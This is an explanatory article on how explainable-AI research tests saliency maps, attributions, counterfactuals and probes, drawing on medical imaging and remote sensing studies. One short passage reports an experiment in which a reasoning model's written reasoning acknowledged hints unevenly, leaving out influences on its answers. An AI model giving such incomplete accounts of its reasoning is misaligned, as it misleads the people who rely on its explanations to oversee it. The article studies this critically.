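# How studies of explainable AI test their explanations, and what the explanations are for

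## What an explanation method is and what it means to test one

Explainable AI is a field of machine learning that tries to show people how a model works, or why it gave a particular output. Neural networks compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers. An explanation method is a procedure that produces a readable account of such a model or one of its outputs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms that humans understand. Some methods explain the whole model, but most explain one prediction at a time.

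An explanation method can give a wrong account of a model. The method is itself a computation, usually a much simpler one than the model, and it has to leave things out. Testing a method means finding out whether its accounts are right, or whether they help someone do something, and those two questions can have different answers. Researchers test methods in several ways and for several purposes, but about one in three of the method papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed relied only on examples judged by eye.

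### One X-ray, one prediction, one map

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network to read chest X-rays, using about 76,000 images from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network scores each X-ray for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and flags any finding whose score passes a threshold. Beside the flag, software can show a saliency map, which is the same X-ray with colour over the regions that mattered most according to the explanation method.

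Grad-CAM, a widely used method for image networks, makes the map from a coarse grid that the network computes near its output. The grid divides the X-ray into 10 by 10 positions and has 1,024 numbers at each position, one for each channel. Each channel responds to a pattern the network learned in training. For every channel, Grad-CAM computes the gradient at each position, meaning how much the score for the finding would rise if the channel's value there rose slightly, and uses the average as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the grid over the X-ray.

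In this particular network the arithmetic has a neat consequence. Write A_k(u,v) for the value of channel k at position (u,v), w_k for its weight, z for the finding's score and b for a constant that the network adds to it. Before the negative totals go, and up to a constant factor, the map is

M(u,v) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u,v), and its sum over all 100 positions is 100 × (z − b).

So the map spreads the score itself over the grid. It is still somewhat imprecise, because each grid position depends on a wide area of the original X-ray, but the map colours only the part directly beneath that position.

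The map means roughly that the coloured regions of this X-ray raised the score for this finding more than the other regions did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision, and therefore as something one can check. The map doesn't show that the patient is ill at that spot, or which property of the region mattered. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect the eye disease glaucoma from photographs of the retina. The maps marked the optic disc, which is where clinicians look too. But clinicians compare the disc with the smaller cup inside it, while the networks' outputs shifted with the size of the disc alone, which is no sign of glaucoma, so the maps may have marked the right region even though the networks used the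 wrong property of it.

### Other forms of explanation

A saliency map is one kind of feature attribution, an explanation that gives every input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Attribution methods do not need access to the network's internals. LIME cuts an image into patches, blanks out random sets of them, and records how the output changes. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per X-ray. LIME then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the patches left visible, and each patch's weight in the formula becomes its score. SHAP, the other common method of this type, uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature joins those already included, averaged over every order in which the features could join.

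LIME's formula is also a simple substitute model, since the explanation implies that the network behaves like the formula for inputs close to the one being explained. Researchers also fit decision trees or lists of rules to stand in for a whole model, and often report how frequently the substitute gives the same output as the original. High agreement is reassuring about the outputs, but two procedures can give the same output in every case and still compute it differently.

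A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained image generators to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 resemble those of patients with it. The generators clouded the lungs, as radiologists would expect, but they also added and removed the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Running the model on a counterfactual shows whether the output flips, but finding out which of the changes flipped it takes more work.

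Other methods describe the inside of the model in terms of concepts or internal features. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses those numbers as features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can name each one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns against an assumption common in this work, that a model uses any concept that can be read from its internal numbers. Its example is a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from that network's activity with better than trivial accuracy.

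Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out things that affected the answer, though readers naturally take it as an account of how the answer came about. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, worked through 445 logic puzzles that contained hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

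All of these explain a model that already exists. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish them from interpretable models, which designers keep small and explicit enough for people to follow the decision logic directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer an interpretable model where one is feasible, but nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other.

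### Why accuracy does not settle it

A model's accuracy measures how well its outputs match the correct labels, which doesn't depend on the explanations. Replacing every Grad-CAM map with random blotches would not change the network's accuracy. Similarly, a flawless explanation method would correctly describe a bad model's faulty reasoning.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) show that a model can score well on a test without relying on the evidence it should use. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays, using five training sets in which 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays showing the condition had an artificial hospital tag in the lower left corner. The test X-rays carried tags in the same proportions. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing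 and 1 is perfect. AUC rose with the proportion of tagged X-rays and came close to 1 when every positive case had a tag, which meant the networks could identify the condition without using the heart.

Not all the explanation methods detected the network's dependence on the tag. SHAP identified the tag very well. Guided Backpropagation, another gradient-based method, gave the corner similar scores whether or not the network depended on the tag. The network and its accuracy were the same for both methods.

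### Three things to compare an explanation with

If accuracy is no guide, a study must instead compare the explanation with what the model computed, what is true of the data or the world, or what experts expect. People often treat these three standards as the same because they often agree.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a case where they do not. The team pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the NIH, where 1.2% were. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens look different at different hospitals. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two sites. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone predicts the pneumonia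 labels with an AUC of 0.861.

The pneumonia network trained on both sites reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same pool. It scored lower on patients from a single site, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, because the hospital is no clue to the diagnosis when every patient comes from the same one. At a third site, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Zech and colleagues did not show that the pneumonia network used the token itself. Most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so the network could have used many other cues.

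Suppose, though, that a network does rely on the token, and that a saliency map colours the corner where the token sits. The map correctly describes both what the network computed and the pooled data, in which the token does predict pneumonia. But it is wrong about the disease, because the token doesn't cause pneumonia, and it doesn't match what a radiologist expects to see. The token is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not in the places where people will use the model. If the map instead coloured a cloudy patch of lung, it would satisfy the radiologist and fit medical knowledge of pneumonia, but it would misdescribe what the network computed.

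Experts' expectations can also differ from the truth about the data. Sourget and colleagues blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays, in some versions with a whole box around them, and networks trained on these images still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs removed found only 2 of 35 cases of five conditions, including pneumonia. One of the 2 was an enlarged heart, which stays visible when only the lungs are removed. So something in the rest of the image predicts the labels, and the resident mostly did not know how to use it. It is most likely a quirk of how the hospital took the images, but the resident's results do not establish that.

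Which comparison matters depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows this with two versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in features not yet included. The interventional version draws values from the whole dataset regardless of the other features, while the observational version uses values consistent with the features already included.

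Suppose a loan model's score is the applicant's income in thousands, and neighbourhood wealth, which the model never uses, rises and falls exactly with income. For an applicant who earns 10 thousand above the average, the interventional version credits income with 10 and neighbourhood wealth with 0. In the observational version, knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever is added first gets the full 10 and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 5. Both calculations are correct, but an applicant who wants to know what the formula did should get the first answer, because the 5 for neighbourhood wealth would mislead them. A scientist looking for everything that goes along with an outcome may prefer the second. This fits the paper's results, in which interventional values were better for changing a loan model's prediction, while observational values recovered more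 of the true features when a sparse model had learned from biological data.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two of the comparisons have standard names. Faithfulness, which Nauta and colleagues call correctness, is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect, whether or not the model works that way. The map of the token is faithful but implausible, and the map of the cloudy lung is plausible but unfaithful. Neither term covers how well an explanation matches the world, which has to be tested with evidence from outside the model.

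Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued for separating plausibility from faithfulness, worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. They also argue that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model made its predictions.

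Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers can inspect every number a network computes but have no agreed way to turn those numbers into reasons. They therefore use indirect tests, unless they have a ground-truth explanation, one they know to be right before they run the method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these indirect tests rest on different assumptions, so their results vary with the task and the model. Any explanation short enough to read loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg would assess how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than simply label it faithful or unfaithful. Faithfulness may not be enough, however. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a correct explanation can still be too coarse to tell anyone much.

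### When the explanation looks odd

When an explanation method produces a map that highlights the corner of a chest X-ray, the network may have used the corner, in which case the map is accurate and the model is bad. Or the network may have used the lungs, and the map is wrong. A radiologist can't tell which is true by looking at the map, because it would look the same in both cases. Nauta and colleagues take this point from earlier work by Gilpin and colleagues.

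Averages over many maps have the same ambiguity. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, Chapagai and colleagues found that the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists asked to mark a single point. The network or Grad-CAM could be responsible for the gap. For a second network, a transformer, the figure was only 38.1%. There they had grounds to suspect Grad-CAM, based on comparing methods rather than on how the maps looked, because LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other about that network and Grad-CAM agreed with neither.

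A map that looks reasonable is not reliable evidence that the network's prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this distinguished the first network's correct flags from its false alarms. On X-rays from the hospital where the network was trained, the AUC was 0.484, about the same as chance.

When an explanation looks wrong, changing the input and observing the model's output shows whether the fault lies with the explanation or the model. DeGrave and colleagues had saliency maps that highlighted the left-right markers on chest X-rays, which was odd enough to cast doubt on the maps. They swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 followed the marker, and changed more than they did after swaps of random patches of the same size. The maps were right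 about the markers, and the networks were at fault. The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which needed a separate test. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

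## Classifying studies by kind of test and by purpose: the remote sensing review

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on chest X-rays to test whether their saliency maps were right. Researchers can publish saliency maps without running an extra experiment like this. Learning how often they do so means reading many studies and sorting them by how they tested their explanations. Sorting them by purpose also helps, because an unchecked map does little harm as an illustration but more if a scientist draws a conclusion from it.

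In *Opening the Black-Box*, Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024) classified about 200 remote sensing studies by how the researchers tested their explanations and what they wanted the explanations for. Remote sensing means observing the Earth from satellites and aircraft, and the studies explained models of crops, forests, floods, air pollution and much else. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues took both classifications from earlier work.

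### Where the two classifications come from

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed sorting tests of explanations into three levels, based on who takes part and how close the task is to real use. As Nauta and colleagues summarise the levels, an application-grounded test gives the explanations to experts, who use them on a real task. A human-grounded test uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and computes a stand-in for quality, such as the size of the explanation or the change in the output when the researcher alters the features that the explanation marks as important.

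Höhl and colleagues give examples of the two levels that involve people. Suresh and colleagues measured how far physicians agreed with a network's classifications of heartbeats. The physicians agreed more when the explanation showed similar heartbeats than when it came from LIME. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked lay people, recruited online, to predict an image classifier's decisions, and found that they predicted more accurately with saliency maps.

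The levels order tests by how close they are to real use, with real use at the top and computed stand-ins at the bottom. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the stand-ins work best after experiments with people have confirmed that the type of model is interpretable. But a test closer to real use is not necessarily a better test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to the physicians too, who may have found one kind of explanation more convincing whether or not it was more faithful.

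The three levels also leave out the most common practice, showing a few explanations that look reasonable. Nauta and colleagues call this anecdotal evidence and contrast it with quantitative evaluation, in which a fixed rule turns explanations into a score. Höhl and colleagues based their classification of tests on this contrast and added toy tasks.

The classification by purpose comes from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*. As Höhl and colleagues use it, there are four reasons to explain a model:

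- to justify, which means accounting for an individual outcome, for instance to someone with a legal right to an explanation;
- to control, which means judging whether the model deserves trust and finding its errors and biases;
- to discover, which means learning something about the process in the world that the model represents;
- to improve, which means using what the explanation shows to make the model better.

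### The kinds of test, with a study for each

Han and colleagues' study of fallen maize provides an example of an anecdotal check. They trained a model to find fallen plants in drone images, and SHAP identified plant height and image texture as key features. The explanation makes sense because fallen maize is shorter than standing maize. In their discussion of agricultural studies, Höhl and colleagues report only one piece of stronger evidence for the explanations, a small survey of experts.

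A toy task is a problem so simple that people can easily see which relationship the explanation should show. Barnes and colleagues used one to test a network that classifies weather and climate images by comparing parts of each image with prototypes, typical examples it learned in training. They adapted an existing design so that the comparison also depends on where in the image a pattern appears. With a toy task, a researcher can decide in advance which pattern in which place determines the label, then check whether the prototypes show it.

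In a quantitative test, Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos applied about ten explanation methods to networks that label the land cover in satellite images. They measured how much each method's explanation changed when they altered the image slightly, how long it took to compute, and how large its file was, as a proxy for how sparse the map was. They also measured how fast the network's accuracy fell as they removed the parts of the image that the explanation marked as most relevant. No method was best overall. Grad-CAM, LIME and Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, were the most stable, but their maps were coarse. Grad-CAM also took the least time to compute.

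Only Paudel and colleagues surveyed experts. Five crop modellers scored how important they thought each feature of a yield-forecasting network should be, and the researchers compared these scores with SHAP's. The modellers then said how far they agreed with each explanation and why. They could understand the explanations and learned something about the networks from them, but they found the task hard, and Höhl and colleagues note that it left room for misconceptions about how the networks behaved.

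This survey is hard to place on Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels. The participants were experts in the field, as an application-grounded test requires, but they rated explanations and did not use them to forecast a harvest. The survey measured plausibility. If SHAP's explanation differed from the modellers' view of a feature, the explanation might have been wrong about the network, the network might have learned something odd, or the modellers might have been wrong about crops.

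### The purposes, with a study for each

Rußwurm and Körner's work on crop classification is an example of control. They compared several networks that identify crops from a season of satellite images, and used gradients to see which dates influenced each network's predictions. The transformer and the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, made little use of cloudy images and relied on fewer dates than the convolutional network did. The comparison is useful to someone deciding which network to trust in a cloudy region.

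The purpose of the study by Biass and colleagues was discovery. They trained a model to predict how badly vegetation suffers after a volcanic eruption and used SHAP to look for the reasons. Damage increased with the depth of the volcanic stones. Crops were the most vulnerable vegetation and forests the least. Höhl and colleagues caution that such explanations do not establish causes, because the model has learned correlations and a faithful explanation can only show those.

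Some studies explain one model to learn about another. An existing physical model of lightning disagreed with satellite observations, so Silva and colleagues trained a machine learning model to predict the size of the disagreement. They then used SHAP to find the conditions associated with it, including heavy convective rain and varied land cover. Höhl and colleagues discuss this study under discovery. It could equally count as control, except that SHAP explained the machine learning model rather than the physical model with the suspected faults.

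The improvement category includes work on explanation methods as well as on models. Weber and colleagues listed five things that researchers can change after seeing an explanation: the training data, the features inside the network, the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), the gradients, or the model itself. Höhl and colleagues added the adaptation of an explanation method to remote sensing, and a large share of the studies they class as improvement do this. For example, Feng and colleagues modified Grad-CAM to locate small targets in radar images more precisely. This improves the explanation method but may not improve the network it explains.

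### Coding two studies

Classifying a study takes several decisions. A fairly clear case is the volcano monitoring study by Beker and colleagues, who trained a network on simulated examples to detect subtle ground deformation in satellite radar data. They then ran it on real data and used Grad-CAM to examine its predictions. The network falsely detected deformation in places such as salt lakes and slopes, because the simulated data had not included the patterns found there. This use of explanations fits the definition of control, since they helped to find a fault.

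Beker and colleagues then retrained the last layer of the network on a mixture of simulated and real data that included the missing patterns, and its predictions improved. So the study also served the second purpose, improvement. Judging by Höhl and colleagues' description, the test of the explanations was anecdotal, because the researchers looked at maps and drew a sensible conclusion.

The better predictions are also evidence, though neither classification covers them. They show that the new training data helped, but not that the Grad-CAM maps were right, because anyone who compared the predictions with the locations of salt lakes could have noticed the same false alarms without Grad-CAM.

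A study by Campos-Taberner and colleagues is harder to classify. They trained a network to identify land use from a time series of satellite images, then altered the inputs to see which ones mattered. The summer images and the red and near-infrared bands contained essential information. The researchers argued that networks used in agriculture have to be interpretable so that farmers receive fair payments under the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy. Höhl and colleagues therefore discuss the study under justification.

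But the review defines justification as explaining individual outcomes, and the finding about summer images describes the network as a whole. A farmer who had lost a payment would still not know why the network got that field wrong. The study's stated motive puts it under justification, but what its explanation does is closer to control. Two careful readers could disagree about this, and a few such disagreements would change the total a lot for a purpose with few studies.

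### Do the kinds of test form a ranking?

Anecdotal checks seem to belong at the bottom of any ranking of the tests. Quantitative tests should not automatically be ranked above toy tasks, because the two compare explanations with different things.

Unlike most quantitative tests, a toy task has a known answer, but the problem is simple. In remote sensing, features are often strongly related across space, time and wavelength. Höhl and colleagues point out that SHAP assumes independent features, and that Grad-CAM has trouble locating objects at the scale at which they appear in satellite images. A toy problem with a few independent features and one large object would not reveal either difficulty. Failing a toy task is therefore strong evidence against a method, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a real satellite image.

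Not all quantitative tests measure faithfulness. Of the four measurements that Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos took, only the one that removed the most relevant parts of the image bears directly on it. A method that produced the same blank map for every image would do well on the other three, which were stability, speed and file size. Even the removal test has a known problem. An image with pieces missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

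Two tests meant to measure faithfulness can also disagree. Kucklick and Müller trained a network to estimate house values from satellite images and tested Grad-CAM on it in two ways. When they hid the regions that Grad-CAM's maps marked, the scores indicated low faithfulness. When they randomised the network's weights, or trained it on shuffled labels, the maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network learned. Both results can be right, because a map can depend on the network and still describe it badly.

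Other scores compare the explanation with the world rather than with the network. Marvasti-Zadeh and colleagues developed Crown-CAM, a method for explaining networks that detect trees from the air, and scored it by how well its maps located the tree crowns. It scored higher than three related methods. That is a good result if the aim is to find trees, but if a network detected trees by their shadows, a faithful map would mark the shadows and score poorly.

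So knowing that a test is "quantitative" doesn't tell us what its number measures. A toy task with a known answer may be more useful for controlling a model than a precise measurement of stability. A forecaster who has to work with the explanations every day may care more about what five crop modellers thought of them, as long as nobody mistakes the modellers' agreement for faithfulness.

### How the review found its studies

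Höhl and colleagues searched the Scopus, Springer and IEEE databases for papers from January 2017 to October 2023. A paper had to match one group of search terms about observing the Earth and another about explaining or interpreting machine learning. They avoided Google Scholar because its results vary with the time and place of the search, so nobody could repeat the search exactly.

The search returned 1,075 papers, or 964 without duplicates. The team rejected 607 after reading the abstracts and could not access three. They read the rest in full, kept 147, and added 60 from their own collections, for a total of 207. A paper qualified only if it discussed the explanations or the interpretability of the model, so using a decision tree without discussing what it showed was not enough. The team also left out reviews and conference papers of fewer than five pages.

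Two features of this procedure affect how far to trust the percentages. Nearly three in ten of the studies came from the authors' own collections, which other researchers could not reproduce by repeating the search. These collections may also lean towards topics the authors work on. In addition, one author could decide on a paper alone, and the others read it only when there was doubt.

The evidence is also getting old. Höhl and colleagues published the review in *IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Magazine* in December 2024, more than a year after the search ended. Practice may have changed since the search, though the counts are large enough that only a large change would reverse them.

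### What the review found

More than 90% of the 207 studies used only anecdotal checks. Höhl and colleagues found 16 studies, about 8%, that scored explanations quantitatively. They also found the three toy tasks and Paudel's survey of five experts. They add that the examples in the anecdotal studies were often arbitrary or cherry-picked.

They suggest that the reason is the difficulty of testing rather than carelessness. Running SHAP takes a few lines of code, but there is no standard way to test the explanation it produces. Someone who studies floods would have to learn about a second field to choose a suitable score, and a good experiment with people takes money and yet another kind of expertise.

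The quantitative tests also concentrate on Grad-CAM and its relatives, although the study by Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos scored LIME as well. SHAP, LIME and similar methods were more widely used. They appeared in more than 94 publications, over 65% of which used no other type of explanation. Another 72 publications used methods that work backwards through a network, mostly Grad-CAM and its relatives.

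That one exception is narrow. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos explained image networks, whereas researchers in remote sensing mostly use SHAP and LIME on models made of decision trees, which take tables of numbers such as rainfall, slope and temperature. A score for LIME on a satellite photograph is weak evidence about SHAP on a table of weather data, because the features are different and removing one means something different.

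Control is the most common purpose, and justification is rare. Purposes also vary by subject. Researchers in long-established areas such as land-cover mapping and agriculture mostly want to know whether they can trust their models. Discovery is more common in areas where machine learning is newer, such as atmospheric monitoring.

Quantitative tests are concentrated in land-cover mapping, which accounts for 36 of the studies. Developers of explanation methods like to test them there because good datasets exist and judging the output takes little expertise. Anyone can see whether an explanation highlights the lake in a picture of a lake, whereas nobody can check an explanation of ozone levels by eye.

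The coding is not perfectly consistent. An appendix to the review says that no agricultural study used quantitative metrics, but the main text describes one that did. A single error like this does not matter for a figure of over 90%, but it could for a claim about a small category.

### The gap, and what would prove it

These results suggest that researchers test explanations where explanations are least needed. Most of the tests are in land-cover mapping, where the answer is often visible in the image, while scientists draw new conclusions from explanations mostly in fields where few people have tested them.

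The totals are consistent with this but do not prove it. To do that, someone would have to cross-tabulate the two classifications, which means counting how many studies with each purpose used each kind of test. Let n be the number of studies, q the number with a quantitative score and d the number that aim at discovery. The number of studies that do both must lie between

max(0, q + d − n) and min(q, d).

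Here n, the number of studies, is 207, and q, the number with a quantitative score, is 16. Suppose 60 studies aimed at discovery. Then anywhere from 0 to 16 of them (0% to 27%) could have a quantitative score. We could conclude from the totals that at least 44 had no such score, but not whether discovery studies had one less often than the average of 8%. We could conclude even less about a rare purpose. If only 10 studies aimed at justification, anywhere from none to all of them could have a score.

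The pattern across subjects doesn't show how many studies that aim at discovery use quantitative tests, either. Quantitative tests are common in land-cover mapping and discovery is a common aim in atmospheric work, but the few atmospheric studies that use them might be the ones that aim at discovery.

A cross-tabulation would probably make improvement look well tested. Many of the studies in that column adapt an explanation method, and someone who proposes a new version of Grad-CAM has an obvious reason to score it against the old one. Those scores would show that one explanation method did better than another, not that explanations had helped anyone improve a model. To avoid confusing the two, a reader would have to count separately the studies that changed a model, such as Beker's.

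Studies with two purposes raise a similar difficulty. Beker's study would count under both control and improvement, so a single score in such a study would appear in two columns, even if it was relevant to only one. Even a full cross-tabulation would show only how many explanations had gone untested, not how many of those were wrong.

### Other ways to sort the same studies

Nauta and colleagues classify tests more finely, by which of twelve properties of a good explanation each one measures. Höhl and colleagues describe these properties in three groups: the content of the explanation, how it presents that content, and its relevance to the user. Under this scheme, the measurements by Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos no longer share one label. Removing the most relevant parts of the image tests correctness, which belongs with content, as does stability. File size belongs with presentation, and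 the time a method takes is not a property of the explanation.

This makes it harder for a study that has only timed an explanation to get credit for testing it. But coding takes longer and needs more judgement, because the coder has to answer twelve questions about each paper, whereas Höhl and colleagues mostly had to recognise which of three kinds of test a paper used.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels would usually group toy tasks and quantitative scores together as functionally-grounded tests, because neither needs participants. The anecdotal studies, over 90% of the total, would have no level. Classifying the studies this way would show that almost nobody in remote sensing has tested explanations on their intended users, but it would usually not separate tests with a known answer from tests without one.

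In a 2023 review, Leluschko and Tholen instead grouped remote sensing studies by the audience for their explanations. They found that people other than developers were underrepresented. This is consistent with the small number of studies that aim at justification, since farmers often need a decision justified but developers rarely do. Sorting by audience also avoids the problem with the study of farm payments, whose stated motive and actual explanation pointed to different purposes.

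None of these schemes directly records whether the researchers knew the right explanation before they ran the method. Researchers do know it in toy tasks and in some more realistic tests from climate science that Höhl and colleagues describe. Mamalakis and colleagues built an artificial climate dataset from a formula they had chosen, so they could work out what each input contributed and compare several explanation methods with the answer. Other researchers have written programs that generate artificial satellite images, with control over the terrain, the weather and the movement of vehicles, but Höhl and colleagues found no study that had used those images to compare explanation methods.

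## Anecdotal checks: showing a few examples that look right

Most of the remote sensing studies, like many of the method papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, tested their explanations only with an anecdotal check. The researchers usually show a figure with a handful of inputs, the explanation of each, and perhaps an older method's explanations for comparison, then remark that the new explanations make sense. For example, a saliency map colours the ears of a cat, and the researchers conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

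Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give this example in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* and say that researchers too often assume, without checking, that the examples are typical and that the method describes the network at all.

The figure is persuasive anyway because, as Leavitt and Morcos note, a vivid picture produces a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. It is also hard for such a picture to look wrong. A map that coloured the cat's whiskers, eyes or tail would have made sense too, and only one that coloured the sofa would have raised doubts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up this complaint and calls for claims with predictable effects and clear criteria for failure. For instance, an author could predict that covering the ears will lower the cat score more than covering any other patch of the same size, and a test could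 show that prediction to be false.

### The arithmetic of choosing examples

Suppose a method's maps have nothing to do with the network but look right by luck on 20% of images. An author inspects 20 images and wants four good ones for a figure. If the images are independent, the chance of finding at least four is

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ_{k=0}^{3} C(20,k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20−k) ≈ 1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

A worthless method therefore yields a convincing figure about 59% of the time, and more than 99% of the time if the author inspects 50 images. If the author draws four images at random and prints all four, the chance that they all look right is 0.2^4, or 1 in 625. The two figures would look the same, so a reader has to know how the author chose the images. Leavitt and Morcos point out that people also cherry-pick unintentionally, and someone who is just looking for a "clear" example will tend to pass over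 the bad maps.

Random selection removes this problem, but four examples are still very few. If a share f of all the maps look wrong, four random ones will all look right with probability (1 − f)^4. This stays above 5% until f reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

If four randomly chosen examples all look right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Getting the upper limit below 10% takes 29 random examples without a failure, and getting it below 5% takes 59. That many won't fit in a figure, but they can go in an appendix. These limits apply to how often the maps look wrong, which may differ from how often they are wrong.

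Authors can also choose among several explanations of the same input. Many counterfactual methods search at random, so each run may suggest a different change. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the criterion for choosing among them. In their example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and worked two more years. The lender says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, but it withheld one that changed only her gender.

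They then played both lender and auditor on the Adult dataset, which comes from US census records. The lender generated ten counterfactuals per person and claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, but avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor, who had the code and could rerun everything, found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but in 8 of the first 100, an available explanation had fewer changes than the reported one. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10 random cases would have about a 43% chance of finding nothing wrong. Finding one better alternative proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every explanation the procedure could have produced. A lender can also look at the explanations and then announce a criterion that favours the chosen one.

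### Randomising the network

A large random sample would not test the other assumption, that the maps depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the maps changed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested in two ways whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, the researchers took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked back in 17 stages until no learned weights were left. They also randomised single layers on their own. In the second, they shuffled the labels of small images of digits and clothing and trained networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of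 the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a lot in both tests. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, even across the whole network. Nor did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. On shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still marked plausible parts of the digit. Guided Backpropagation also failed to reveal the hospital tag in Sun and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

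For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers looked at the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, and multiplies the total by the difference between the image and the blank. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps through several stages of randomisation, but randomisation scrambled the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, almost at once. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when the signs were ignored but fell to zero when they were included. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

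### Why the maps looked like outlines

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in an image without using a network. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to Guided Backpropagation's.

They explained the resemblance with a very small network. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get its output l. Write w_km for the filter's weights, and let a be 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. Then the gradient for the pixel at (i,j) is

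∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_{k,m} a_{i+k,j+m} w_km, with k and m running from −1 to 1.

In an even patch of sky, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel there gets the same score. At the edge of a wing, some values are 1 and others are 0, so the score changes. The map therefore traces the wing even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks. Methods that multiply by the input also show the object for another reason. The background of a digit image is zero, so its score is zero too, and only the digit can appear in the map.

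Edges also catch people's attention. Leavitt and Morcos observe that maps emphasising edges tend to agree with human experience regardless of what the network does.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined eight methods, including Guided Backpropagation, that work backwards through a network using modified rules in place of the ordinary gradient. For every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the weights of the later layers. This is a serious fault, since those layers turn the detected patterns into a choice between classes.

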